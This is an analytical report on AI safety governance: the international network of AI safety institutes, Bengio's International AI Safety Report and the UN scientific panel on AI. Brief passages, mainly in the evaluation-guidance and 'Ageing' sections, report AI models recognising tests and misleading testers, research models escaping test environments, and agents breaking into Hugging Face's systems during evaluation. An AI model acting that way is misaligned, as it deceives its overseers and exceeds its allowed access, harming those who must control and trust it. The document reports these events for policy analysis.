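In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed *Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026). It is for outside evaluators who use existing benchmarks and automated grading. Many of its recommendations address problems that came up in the joint tests.

An evaluator should first define what the test should measure, then choose a benchmark that measures it. A benchmark is a poor choice if all the best models score near the maximum, or if its questions may have been in a model's training data. Next, the evaluator works out which instructions and settings let the model show what it can do, a process called *capability elicitation*.

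The guidance warns against using the same questions to choose the settings and to report the result, because tuning on the test questions inflates the score. As a starting point, the members recommend using two to five questions for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. With 100 questions, an evaluator might explore with three, tune with 73 and hold back the other 24 until the settings are fixed.

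Evaluators should then try a small run before paying for a full one, and record the model version, the settings and every answer. They should read transcripts to look for cheating, refusals and signs that the model has identified the task as a test. If an AI model does the grading, people should check a sample of its grades. An evaluator who gets a much lower score than the developer should investigate, because a cloud provider may be running a weakened version of the model.

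This advice is sensible and could help a newcomer avoid several common mistakes. But the guidance leaves out tests of agents, attacks on safeguards, and studies of whether AI helps people do something dangerous, all of which are among the British institute's most important tests. It also leaves out how to interpret results, although shared interpretation was one of the network's four original aims. For much of the detail, it refers readers to NIST AI 800-2, the American draft on the same subject.

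The clearest sign of uptake so far is on the Australian government's website, where the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) recommends the guidance to evaluators. Australia helped write the guidance, so this is little evidence that anyone else will use it. There is demand for help with evaluation. According to IDinsight (2026), government officials at the 2026 AI for Good summit in Geneva complained that they had no dependable way to evaluate the AI systems they were being offered or already using. Many were probably thinking of systems for clinics, farms or welfare offices, and a guide to benchmarks covers only part of what they need.

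### What members can safely share

The British and American institutes know far more than the other members because they test models from leading companies before release. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs?* (Thurnherr, 2025) examines how much of this information they should share. Sharing could help other institutes avoid duplicating work and could bring the institutes' standards closer together, so companies would face fewer conflicting demands. But a leak could help a rival state or a criminal, and companies that lost trust in an institute could stop giving it access to their models.

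Thurnherr proposes asking whether any piece of information could contain a company's secrets, and whether leaking it could help someone build more capable models or endanger national security.

| Answers | What to do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| No to both | Share by default | Testing standards, software such as Inspect, lessons on running an institute |
| Unclear | Decide case by case | Detailed test methods, results shared after a model's release |
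| Yes to either | Keep from the network, perhaps share with a close ally | Results before release, access to unreleased models, model weights |

The network's publications fit the top row. The joint tests used mostly public benchmarks, and the models named in the first two were already available to anyone. This makes cooperation easy, but it also means a member such as Kenya or Australia can't count on the network to warn it about a dangerous model before release. The British and American institutes can exchange pre-release test results directly, which gives them less reason to press for a stronger network.

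The members have not agreed on a common rule for sharing information. In July 2026 Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by ISED, the Canadian industry ministry. According to the AI Security Institute, the Canadian institute would still have evaluators withhold sensitive test questions on weapons or hacking, and details of how to get round safeguards. That would protect dangerous information but would not settle what the British and American institutes should share with the other eight members.

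Membership also gives a country little protection when governments disagree. Britain was already coordinating the network when its institute temporarily lost access to new American models in September 2026.

### Speed, depth and China

The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, praised the network's funding and joint testing in *CAIP Celebrates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). The best evidence for the network is that its members have learned from each other. The first test exposed differences in method that none of the three teams would easily have noticed alone, which made the second test go more smoothly. Small institutes also got practice in work that some of them could not have organised themselves.

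The network has also been slow. Its first guidance came twenty-six months after the Seoul statement and covers one of the simpler kinds of test. The members had finished a joint test of agents a year earlier, but they left guidance on agents for later. By the time the first guidance came out, research models had escaped their test environments at three companies. In 2026, an institute that needed to test an agent safely would have learned more from the members' individual publications than from the network's guide.

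It may be unfair to judge the network by its speed, since its members have to agree with each other and several had only just hired their first staff. The lack of depth in its work is harder to excuse. The third test involved nine of the network's ten members, but its main part ran each combination of language and model only once, so the results can't reliably show how much safety varies between languages.

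Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* noted before the first meeting that China was absent, even though it had attended the Bletchley summit. China's absence matters more now that Chinese developers make the best open-weight models. The British and American institutes can download and test those models without China's help, but they can't see what Chinese companies are testing before release, and Chinese experts have no say in the network's guidance.

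Inviting China would also have had a drawback, because members already hesitate to share sensitive results with allies and would probably share less with a rival present. It might still be worth involving Chinese researchers in low-risk work, such as comparing how different teams score the same public model. The network's Mandarin results came from an Australian team, which could at least have compared its findings with those of testers in China.

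## How is the International AI Safety Report made, and who uses it?

About 30 researchers write the Report, government-nominated experts comment on the drafts, and the chair, Yoshua Bengio, decides the final wording. Its documented uses are mostly modest. Governments publish it on their websites, lawyers summarise it for their readers, and a member of its advisory panel used its publication to call for a German institute.

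### How an edition gets written

The rules for producing the report date from February 2024, three months after the Bletchley summit. Under the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair sets the scope, picks the writers and makes the final decisions about the content. Because the field moves fast, the writers may cite studies that have not yet been peer-reviewed, but they must point out the limits of the evidence.

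Governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel. Its nominees come from the EU, the United Nations, the OECD (a group of mostly wealthy countries) and the 30 countries that Britain invited to Bletchley, according to the UK government's notice about the panel's members, *International AI Safety Report*. The nominees don't have to be officials. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) lists a Commerce Department official for the United States, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences for China, and a Sony employee for Japan. Panel members comment on the drafts and are responsible for promoting the findings at home.

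The 2026 edition took about a year to produce, including planning from February to July 2025. Outside specialists reviewed early drafts, which the writers then combined into one text (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The panel, companies, non-profit groups and 24 senior advisers commented on that text, and Bengio and the writers decided what to change. Under the 2024 rules, a panel member who still objects to the near-final version can have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix.

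AI companies had no part in the interim report of May 2024. Bengio (2024) explains in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that he left them out to avoid conflicts of interest, although the report cites their research. He then invited them to submit evidence. Fourteen companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, reviewed the 2025 edition. Eighteen reviewed the 2026 edition, this time including OpenAI. The Chinese developer Zhipu, since renamed Z.ai, reviewed the 2025 edition, but no Chinese developer is listed as a reviewer of the 2026 edition.

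The secretariat runs the process. Under the rules, it collects the panel's comments, coordinates the edits, and advises Bengio on whom to appoint and how to make the text suitable for policymakers. In 2026, nine of its members worked at the British institute and five at Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. The UK government (2025) promised to provide the secretariat until the participating countries agree on a permanent international home, and it was still doing so a year later.

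Bengio wrote in both 2024 and 2025 that the British government had agreed to the writers' complete independence. The rules support his claim, since they give British officials no vote on the findings. But the people who sort the comments probably have some influence over which objections get attention.

### The chair's last word

The UK government says the report's rules drew on the practice of the UN's climate panel. But they omit that panel's best-known procedure, in which governments approve the summary line by line.

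In 2024, Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe, objected that the tone of the interim report was "excessively negative" and feared that policymakers would think the outlook was bleak whatever they did. He also wanted more on education, democracy and human rights. Bengio published the report with these objections at the back. If governments had needed to agree on every line, Ireland could have held out for a softer text.

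Giving Bengio the final say makes the Report faster to produce and probably blunter. The team produced the interim report within about six months of the Bletchley summit, and no government could strike out a finding that embarrassed its own industry. But the findings also don't commit any government. A minister who dislikes the Report can call it Bengio's opinion, which would be harder if the minister's own officials had approved the text. Each full edition makes the findings easier to dismiss by including a disclaimer that the text may not represent the views of the governments that supported the work.

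Some proposals fall between these two approaches. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), a proposal from Oxford for the UN's own panel on AI, would let an advisory council change a report's wording by a two-thirds vote on each amendment. The council would also approve the whole text, by consensus if possible and by two-thirds if not. On a council of 30, softening a sentence would take 20 votes, so neither Ireland nor the United States could do it alone. But 11 members could block the whole report, a power that Bengio's panel does not have.

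The panel seems to have rarely used its right to dissent. Seoighe's objections are the only ones in the interim report's appendix, and neither full edition lists such an appendix in its contents. The members may have agreed with the text or seen little point in adding a dissent in an appendix.

### The editions so far

| Publication | Date | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | First summary, by 75 experts |
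| First full report | January 2025 | 96 experts, company reviewers, a section on open-weight models |
| First Key Update | October 2025 | Changes in AI's abilities and in several risks |
| Second Key Update | November 2025 | Safeguards and risk management |
| Second full report | February 2026 | Over 100 experts, fewer risks, forecasts and scenarios |

The interim report and both full reports each came out shortly before a summit. For each report, a British minister and a minister from the country hosting or co-hosting the summit (South Korea, France and then India) introduced the findings in separate forewords, except that the British and French ministers signed a joint one. Publishing before a summit gives the Report an audience at a predictable time but ties its publication date to the diplomatic calendar.

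Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, explain that they publish Key Updates because one publication a year can't keep up with a field where important changes take months or even weeks. Introducing the November update, Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, described better techniques for training safer models and monitoring their outputs, but warned that it was often uncertain how well these techniques prevented harm.

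For the 2026 edition, the OECD supplied four scenarios of AI progress up to 2030, from stagnation to rapid acceleration. As of early December 2026, a third edition does not seem to have come out. It would be due in early 2027 if Bengio's team keeps to its yearly schedule.

### How the evidence on biological weapons changed

In May 2024, the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* concluded that general-purpose AI posed no "clear current threat" in biology. The few studies available did not clearly show that a model would help someone obtain a dangerous pathogen more than the internet would. Nobody had tested whether models helped people with practical laboratory work. The report did not assess chemical weapons, citing insufficient research.

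By January 2025 the writers had more test results, and the section also covered chemical weapons. Models' accuracy at spotting errors in laboratory plans had risen from 57% to 73%. One model had scored 100% on simulated mass production of a weapon and 80% on simulated delivery, but the details of those tests were not public, so the writers could not tell how realistic they were. No one had yet published results on how well novices did laboratory work with a model's instructions.

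The October 2025 update added a study in which a model outperformed 94% of the experts tested at troubleshooting virology procedures. By then, OpenAI had released models with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, and Anthropic had taken similar precautions. The update still described the evidence as limited and contested.

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues cited an experiment on whether AI models could help people acquire a biological weapon. Models without the relevant safeguards helped people substantially more than the internet alone. The tasks were harmless substitutes for the real steps, because studying those might break national security laws or the treaty banning such weapons. Earlier experiments had found little or no effect, but they were small and used older models.

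The main conclusion had therefore changed in less than two years from no clear evidence of extra help to substantial help on substitute tasks. This was partly because models improved and partly because hardly anyone had done the necessary experiments in 2024, so the lack of evidence then was weak reassurance.

The new experiment came from Anthropic, which was testing its own model. The International AI Safety Report marks company sources with an asterisk, and its biology section has many of them. A company has little reason to exaggerate the danger of a product it is about to sell, though it may want to look careful. A result from a tester with nothing to sell is more convincing. The British institute published one in December 2025, reporting that novices using AI wrote much better plans for producing live virus. This came just too late for the report, which used evidence from before that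 month.

The 2026 edition does not settle how large the real danger is. An attacker would still need equipment, controlled materials and the ability to carry out complex procedures. But a survey of 375 specialised AI tools for biology found that only 3% had any safeguards, and many of the most capable tools are free to download.

### The American refusal

A Commerce Department official represented the United States on the panel for the interim report and the 2025 edition. The United States commented on drafts of the 2026 edition but declined to back the final version, Bengio confirmed in an interview when it came out. It is unclear whether American officials objected to the content or were withdrawing from international agreements in general. The Commerce Department did not answer the interviewer's request for comment.

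The other 29 countries stayed. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a summary on Bengio's website, gives the new number. The full report mentions nominees from "over 30 countries and international organisations", a total that includes the EU, the UN and the OECD. A reader could easily miss that the country with most of the leading developers had left.

The refusal probably changed little in the text, because the panel could only advise, many of the writers and advisers work at American universities, and American companies reviewed the draft. If governments had to approve the text line by line, the United States could have delayed publication or demanded changes. The bigger loss is that no panel member now has the job of promoting the findings inside the American government.

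Bengio said in the interview that "the greater the consensus around the world, the better". The United States endorsed the Delhi declaration later that month, so it was not refusing every international text on AI. But the declaration was mostly about access, skills and growth, while the Report is about risk.

### Who uses it

Some of the credit given to the Report is for influence it was only expected to have. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the press release for the launch, said the findings "will inform discussions" at the Delhi summit. The summit's declaration never uses the word "safety", so it is hard to see the findings' influence there, though delegates may well have discussed them. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, the organisers of the Paris summit a year earlier had put the discussion of the Report in a back room.

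There is better evidence that governments help to distribute the Report. The Australian government's web page *International AI safety report 2026* (2025, updated 2026) summarises the findings and names Australia's panel member, Liming Zhu of the national science agency, and the Australian groups that contributed. Officials evidently thought the Report worth recommending, but Australia helped to produce it, so the page is weak evidence of how uninvolved governments regard it.

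In Germany, Antonio Krüger used the publication of the 2026 edition to call for a national institute. He had been Germany's nominee on the panel for the two earlier editions, so he was doing roughly what the panel was set up for. But the debate about Claude Mythos probably contributed more to the government's decision that June, and the Report may only have helped prepare for it.

Lawyers also read it. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards*, a law-firm briefing, covers the findings on what AI can do, what risks it poses and how developers manage them. The briefing is a small piece of evidence that the Report has readers outside the governments and institutes behind it.

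None of these cases shows that the report changed what a government did. An official risk assessment, law or court judgment that relied on one of its findings would be stronger evidence. Download or citation counts would be weaker, since people can download a report without reading it, or cite it to support a decision they have already made.

Even a large influence would be hard to trace, because the Report makes no recommendations. For example, the Report points out that developers can't recall an open-weight model after releasing it. One government might respond by restricting such models and another by spending more on defences, and both could say they had followed the evidence.

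### Ageing

The most common objection to the Report is that it goes out of date quickly, and Bengio has made it himself. The writers finished the 2025 edition on 5 December 2024. Before it came out, OpenAI announced results for its o3 model, including a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that Bengio had thought was out of reach. He added a note telling readers to keep in mind that AI had improved since the team assessed the risks.

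The Key Updates only partly solved the problem of findings going out of date. In the October 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI systems still had significant weaknesses in carrying out complete cyberattacks without human guidance. Six months later, Mythos Preview completed the British institute's 32-step simulated attack.

In 2024 the International AI Safety Report found broad agreement that existing systems posed no significant risk of loss of control. By October 2025 a few laboratory studies had shown models recognising that they were being tested and misleading the testers. The February 2026 report found that models now regularly recognised tests, but still judged that no current system had the abilities to cause a loss of control. It defined loss of control as a situation in which regaining control would be impossible or extremely costly, and listed three conditions for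 it: enough capability, a tendency to use that capability harmfully, and an environment that gives the system the opportunity.

That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, listed almost the same three conditions in the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) and said that all of them had now occurred together in a real system. The incident was contained, so the February judgement may still hold under its strict definition, but the incident would probably have surprised someone who relied on it. The earlier list of conditions was more useful, because it helped explain an incident that happened after it was written.

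### Authors, advice and emphasis

Bengio, as chair, chooses the writers, so he could be accused of choosing people who agree with him. He is well known for warning that AI could threaten humanity, and he now works at LawZero, a non-profit he founded to develop safer AI. Several of the 2026 writers come from organisations that work on AI risk, such as Apollo Research and SaferAI. Almost all the writers give North American or European affiliations. The clearest exception is Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, which is based in Beijing.

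The team includes people with opposing views, though. The 2026 edition's senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who shares Bengio's fears, and Arvind Narayanan, a prominent sceptic of such predictions. Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan's frequent co-author, was one of the writers. The section on losing control reports that some experts find human extinction plausible and others think AI will never have the necessary abilities. The rules also require contributors to be open about their interests, so readers can check their affiliations.

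The lack of recommendations can frustrate an official who has to choose a policy. In biology, for instance, the International AI Safety Report sets out the choice between restricting open AI tools and supporting their use in medical research, but it doesn't say which is better. Policymakers face what the report calls an "evidence dilemma", because if they act early they may adopt measures that don't work, and if they wait for proof they may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report aims to inform that choice and leaves the decision to governments.

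Neutrality also makes it easier for China, the EU and Saudi Arabia to nominate people to the same panel, but it wasn't enough to keep the United States on it. The International AI Safety Report is also less neutral than its rules suggest. It concludes that several layers of safeguards work better than one, which comes close to advising developers to use several.

People have also disagreed about which risks the report should cover. The 2026 edition has eight sections on individual risks, down from 13 in the 2025 edition. Bengio's team dropped the sections on bias, privacy, copyright, the environment, market concentration and the global divide in AI research, and added one on human autonomy. Seoighe had asked in 2024 for more attention to human rights, but the team left that subject mainly to others in the 2026 edition.

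Bengio defends the narrower scope by arguing that careful analysis is most valuable where the science is least certain, and that other bodies, including the UN panel, can cover the rest. The 2026 edition still covers current harms, such as fraud, fake sexual images and bad medical advice, as well as catastrophic risks. But the narrower scope fits poorly with what some governments want from the report. In a foreword to the same edition, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote that for India and other developing countries, AI safety is closely tied to inclusion, and called fair access to computing power and data essential.

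## Would there have been a report of this kind without Bletchley?

Governments would probably have set up some shared scientific assessment of AI without the Bletchley summit, because the United Nations was already moving towards one. But the UN panel's first report came out in July 2026, more than two years after Bengio's interim report, and covered a much broader subject. Without the summit, a government-backed report on the risks of frontier AI would have been much less likely by May 2024.

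### An IPCC for AI

People who wanted an international scientific body on AI usually had the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in mind. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded it in 1988, and it published its first assessment two years later. It does no research of its own. According to Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, governments help define its questions, review drafts and approve summaries, while scientists judge the evidence and write the reports. One round of assessment now takes six to seven years. At that pace, an AI panel that began work in November 2023 would publish around 2030.

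Canada and France tried the idea first, proposing an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence inspired by the IPCC in 2018. It started work in 2020 as the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), whose expert groups took on projects about data, jobs and the responsible use of AI but did not publish a regular assessment of what the most advanced models could do. Two G7 governments had therefore backed the idea for five years before Bletchley without producing such a report.

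The OECD, which housed GPAI's secretariat, was perhaps better placed. It had agreed principles for AI in 2019, and it later supplied the scenarios for Bengio's 2026 edition. But China belongs to neither body, so a report from either would have started without Chinese involvement. When the UK government commissioned Bengio, it said the new report would complement the work of the OECD, GPAI and the UN, so officials evidently did not think any of them was already doing the same work.

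Two weeks before the summit, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind and Inflection AI, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, called in the Financial Times for an International Panel on AI Safety. *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman, 2023) describes a panel run by computer scientists instead of diplomats. The panel would gather evidence on what models could do, what risks they posed and where they might be in three years, and leave original research and policy proposals to others. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also called for a body like the IPCC, according to *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis* (International Business Times).

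A fuller version, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023), followed on 27 October. It called for a new organisation with stable funding that would deal only with safety and security. The panel would help to develop international benchmarks, and companies would trust it with detailed information about their models. It was also meant to be free of commercial bias, although two of the proposal's seven authors, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, ran AI companies at the time. Such companies can accept a body that only gathers facts more easily than a regulator, and Suleyman and Schmidt had warned in their article against "over-regulating".

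Bletchley produced something smaller and quicker. Sunak said on 26 October, a week after the newspaper article, that he would propose an expert panel inspired by the IPCC. Officials had probably been considering the idea already, because a week is a short time for a prime minister to take one up from a newspaper. In any case, Suleyman and Schmidt had addressed their proposal to the summit, so it is weak evidence that a report would have come about without Bletchley. They would have needed another government or group of governments to take it up.

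### How the UN reached its own panel

On the day of Sunak's speech, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, launched an advisory body on AI in New York. The UN had first proposed one in 2020, according to Digital Watch's introduction to the UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity*. Sunak spoke about the small but serious risk that humanity could lose control of AI. Guterres spoke mainly about poorer countries, misinformation, discrimination and surveillance, and declined to go into "a host of doomsday scenarios", according to the United Nations' *Press Remarks Launching High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

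Guterres wanted the body's advice in time for the UN's Summit of the Future in September 2024. The body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, made an international scientific panel its first recommendation. It listed the IPCC among the precedents but advised against copying any of them directly. At the summit, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, which committed them to creating the panel. So the UN panel may also have needed a summit, though not Bletchley, to get governments to commit to it.

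Governments then spent 11 months settling the details. The Spanish and Costa Rican ambassadors led the talks, according to Spain's foreign ministry. The calendar on the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* page shows that delegates went through the first draft at least five times in April and May 2025. Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, writes that the bloc wanted governments to give the panel some guidance and to have more say over its members. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Because the two sides could not agree on detailed rules, they left the panel to write its own.

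On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly adopted the resolution that founded the panel without a vote. There were more than 2,600 candidates for membership, according to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, and Guterres recommended 40 of them. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed all 40 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, the United Nations reported. The American representative said that the United States would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence, and objected to the way the UN had chosen the members. Two Americans still sit on the panel, since members do not represent their governments.

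The panel first met in March and launched its report in New York on 1 July, according to CADE's *The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Members wrote it in three months, meeting once in person for three days and more than 60 times online. They called it preliminary, and their next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting in New York in May 2027, according to Mila.

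### The two assessments compared

Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Both bodies review existing research, and neither makes policy recommendations.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Founding decision | British commission at Bletchley, November 2023 | General Assembly resolution, August 2025 |
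| Subject | Capabilities and risks of the most advanced AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, except military uses |
| Choice of people | Bengio picks the writers, and governments and international organisations nominate advisers | The Secretary-General proposes 40 members and the General Assembly appoints them |
| Final say on the text | Bengio | The members, by "broad consensus" |
| First publication | May 2024 | July 2026 |
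| Money and staff | Mainly the British government | UN staff, with contributions from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund |
| Political backing | 29 countries in 2026 | 117 votes for the appointments |
| American position | Declined to back the 2026 edition | Voted against the appointments |

For readers, the most important difference is what the two reports cover. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) covers health, education, farming, jobs, human rights and child safety as well as dangerous capabilities. A health ministry wondering whether an AI screening tool will help its clinics will find more in it than in Bengio's report, but an official worried about biological weapons will probably find less. The UN panel says it cannot yet draw confident conclusions about terrorists and other private actors using AI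 to make such weapons.

The UN panel is also more international. Its members come from all five of the UN's regional groups, including people from Burkina Faso, Ethiopia, Iran and Russia, while almost everyone who wrote Bengio's 2026 edition works in North America or Europe. This should make countries that had no part in the summits more likely to listen to the panel. It may also make agreement harder, since 40 people must broadly accept the text and Bengio cannot settle a dispute alone.

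### Doubts about the UN panel's independence

A week after the panel published its report, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden objected that it had not shown how it would stay independent of governments and companies. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) pointed out that the panel named its donors but not what they had given or on what conditions. The panel also published no declarations of members' interests. The researchers stressed that none of this was evidence that anyone had captured the panel.

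The point about members' interests seems the most serious. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires candidates to disclose conflicts of interest when nominated, and members to keep disclosing them after appointment. But it does not require the UN to publish these disclosures, so a reader cannot check whether a member has a financial stake in a finding.

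Tucker and colleagues also asked whether governments could filter the panel's findings, as they can with the IPCC's summaries. The panel has a better answer here, because the resolution gives governments no power to approve the text and the members state that they had full discretion over its content. As UN experts, they have each promised not to take instructions from any government. The people who help them with drafting and editing are accountable to the panel on matters of substance. But the report that Tucker and colleagues criticised already included all of this, and they wanted published procedures as well as promises.

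The UN's role is harder to defend. Oweke writes that governments did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies alone to support the panel, because UN agencies compete for work and money, so they asked for help from across the UN system. The panel's report names that office as coordinator of the secretariat. Tucker and colleagues want a firewall between the two, since the office has its own policies to promote.

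They also criticised the report's content. The panel warns that companies design many of the safety tests of their own models, but it relies on results from companies and groups close to them for some of its claims about progress. Its members say in a disclaimer that they don't all agree with every point, but they seldom show where they disagree. Tucker and colleagues also thought that the report gave frontier AI and catastrophic risks too much prominence compared with the harms of existing systems, and that this emphasis matched the research interests of the panel's best-known members. If the critics are right, the UN report is closer to Bengio's than its broad mandate suggests.

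The article disclosed two connections to the panel. Dignum had served on the advisory body that recommended it, and Tech Policy Press, which published the criticism, has received money from the Omidyar Network. Some of the objections apply even more strongly to Bengio's report, which depends on one government for most of its staff, though it marks the sources that come from companies.

### A guide to a world without Bletchley?

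The UN panel is the best available evidence of what would have happened without the summit, but the Report may have helped create it. Britain planned from the start that Bengio's findings would inform the UN's advisory body, and Sunak told delegates at Bletchley that Guterres supported the project. The UN nominated someone to comment on the drafts. The advisory body recommended a panel four months after the interim report came out, when its members could see that an international team could write such a text quickly. If this example persuaded them or the governments that later approved the panel, then without Bletchley the UN panel might have come later or not at all.

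The influence on what the panel wrote is easier to show. Its report cites Bengio's 2026 edition for several claims and also describes policymakers as facing an "evidence dilemma". Some overlap is unsurprising because Bengio had a part in both. He was already on the UN's Scientific Advisory Board when Britain chose him, so the UN might have turned to him anyway.

Bletchley probably had less influence on whether the UN panel existed. Guterres launched the advisory body before the summit met, and the UN had been considering one for three years. Many governments also had a reason unrelated to Bengio's work to want a UN panel. The advisory body looked at seven international AI initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, had joined none of them. Two of the seven were the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul Ministerial Statement. The summits may therefore have helped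 the UN panel by leaving most countries out, but the G7 and OECD initiatives among the seven also left out many of those countries.

The two-year gap between the interim report and the UN's first report could also overstate how much later a report would have appeared without Bletchley. Once Bengio's team was at work, nobody else had much reason to start a similar report. Without that team, the OECD or the G7 might have produced one in 2024 or 2025, or Schmidt and Suleyman might have found other backers.

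The UN's delay came more from diplomacy than from science. More than two years passed between the launch of the advisory body and the panel's first meeting, and the members then needed only three months to write their report. Britain avoided most of that delay by paying for the secretariat and choosing the chair itself. It could have done both without a summit, but other governments would have had less reason to nominate advisers to a British report. The summit persuaded countries as different as China, Saudi Arabia and the United States to do so at once.

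If the UN panel was certain to publish when it did even without Bletchley, and its report is an adequate substitute, the summit mainly gave governments an assessment earlier. For 26 of the roughly 31 months between the interim report and December 2026, or 84%, the UN had published nothing comparable. That share will fall to about 43% by May 2029 if both bodies continue. But for a government that mainly wants to know about the dangers of frontier AI, the UN report is only a partial substitute, so the summit deserves more credit.

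The early start also mattered because the United States, under the Biden administration, took part in Bengio's report at first. An assessment that began in 2026 would have had to win over a government that voted against appointing the UN panel's members.

The UN panel's future is not settled. The General Assembly can reconsider the panel's terms during the session that begins in September 2027, and the panel members' appointments end in February 2029.
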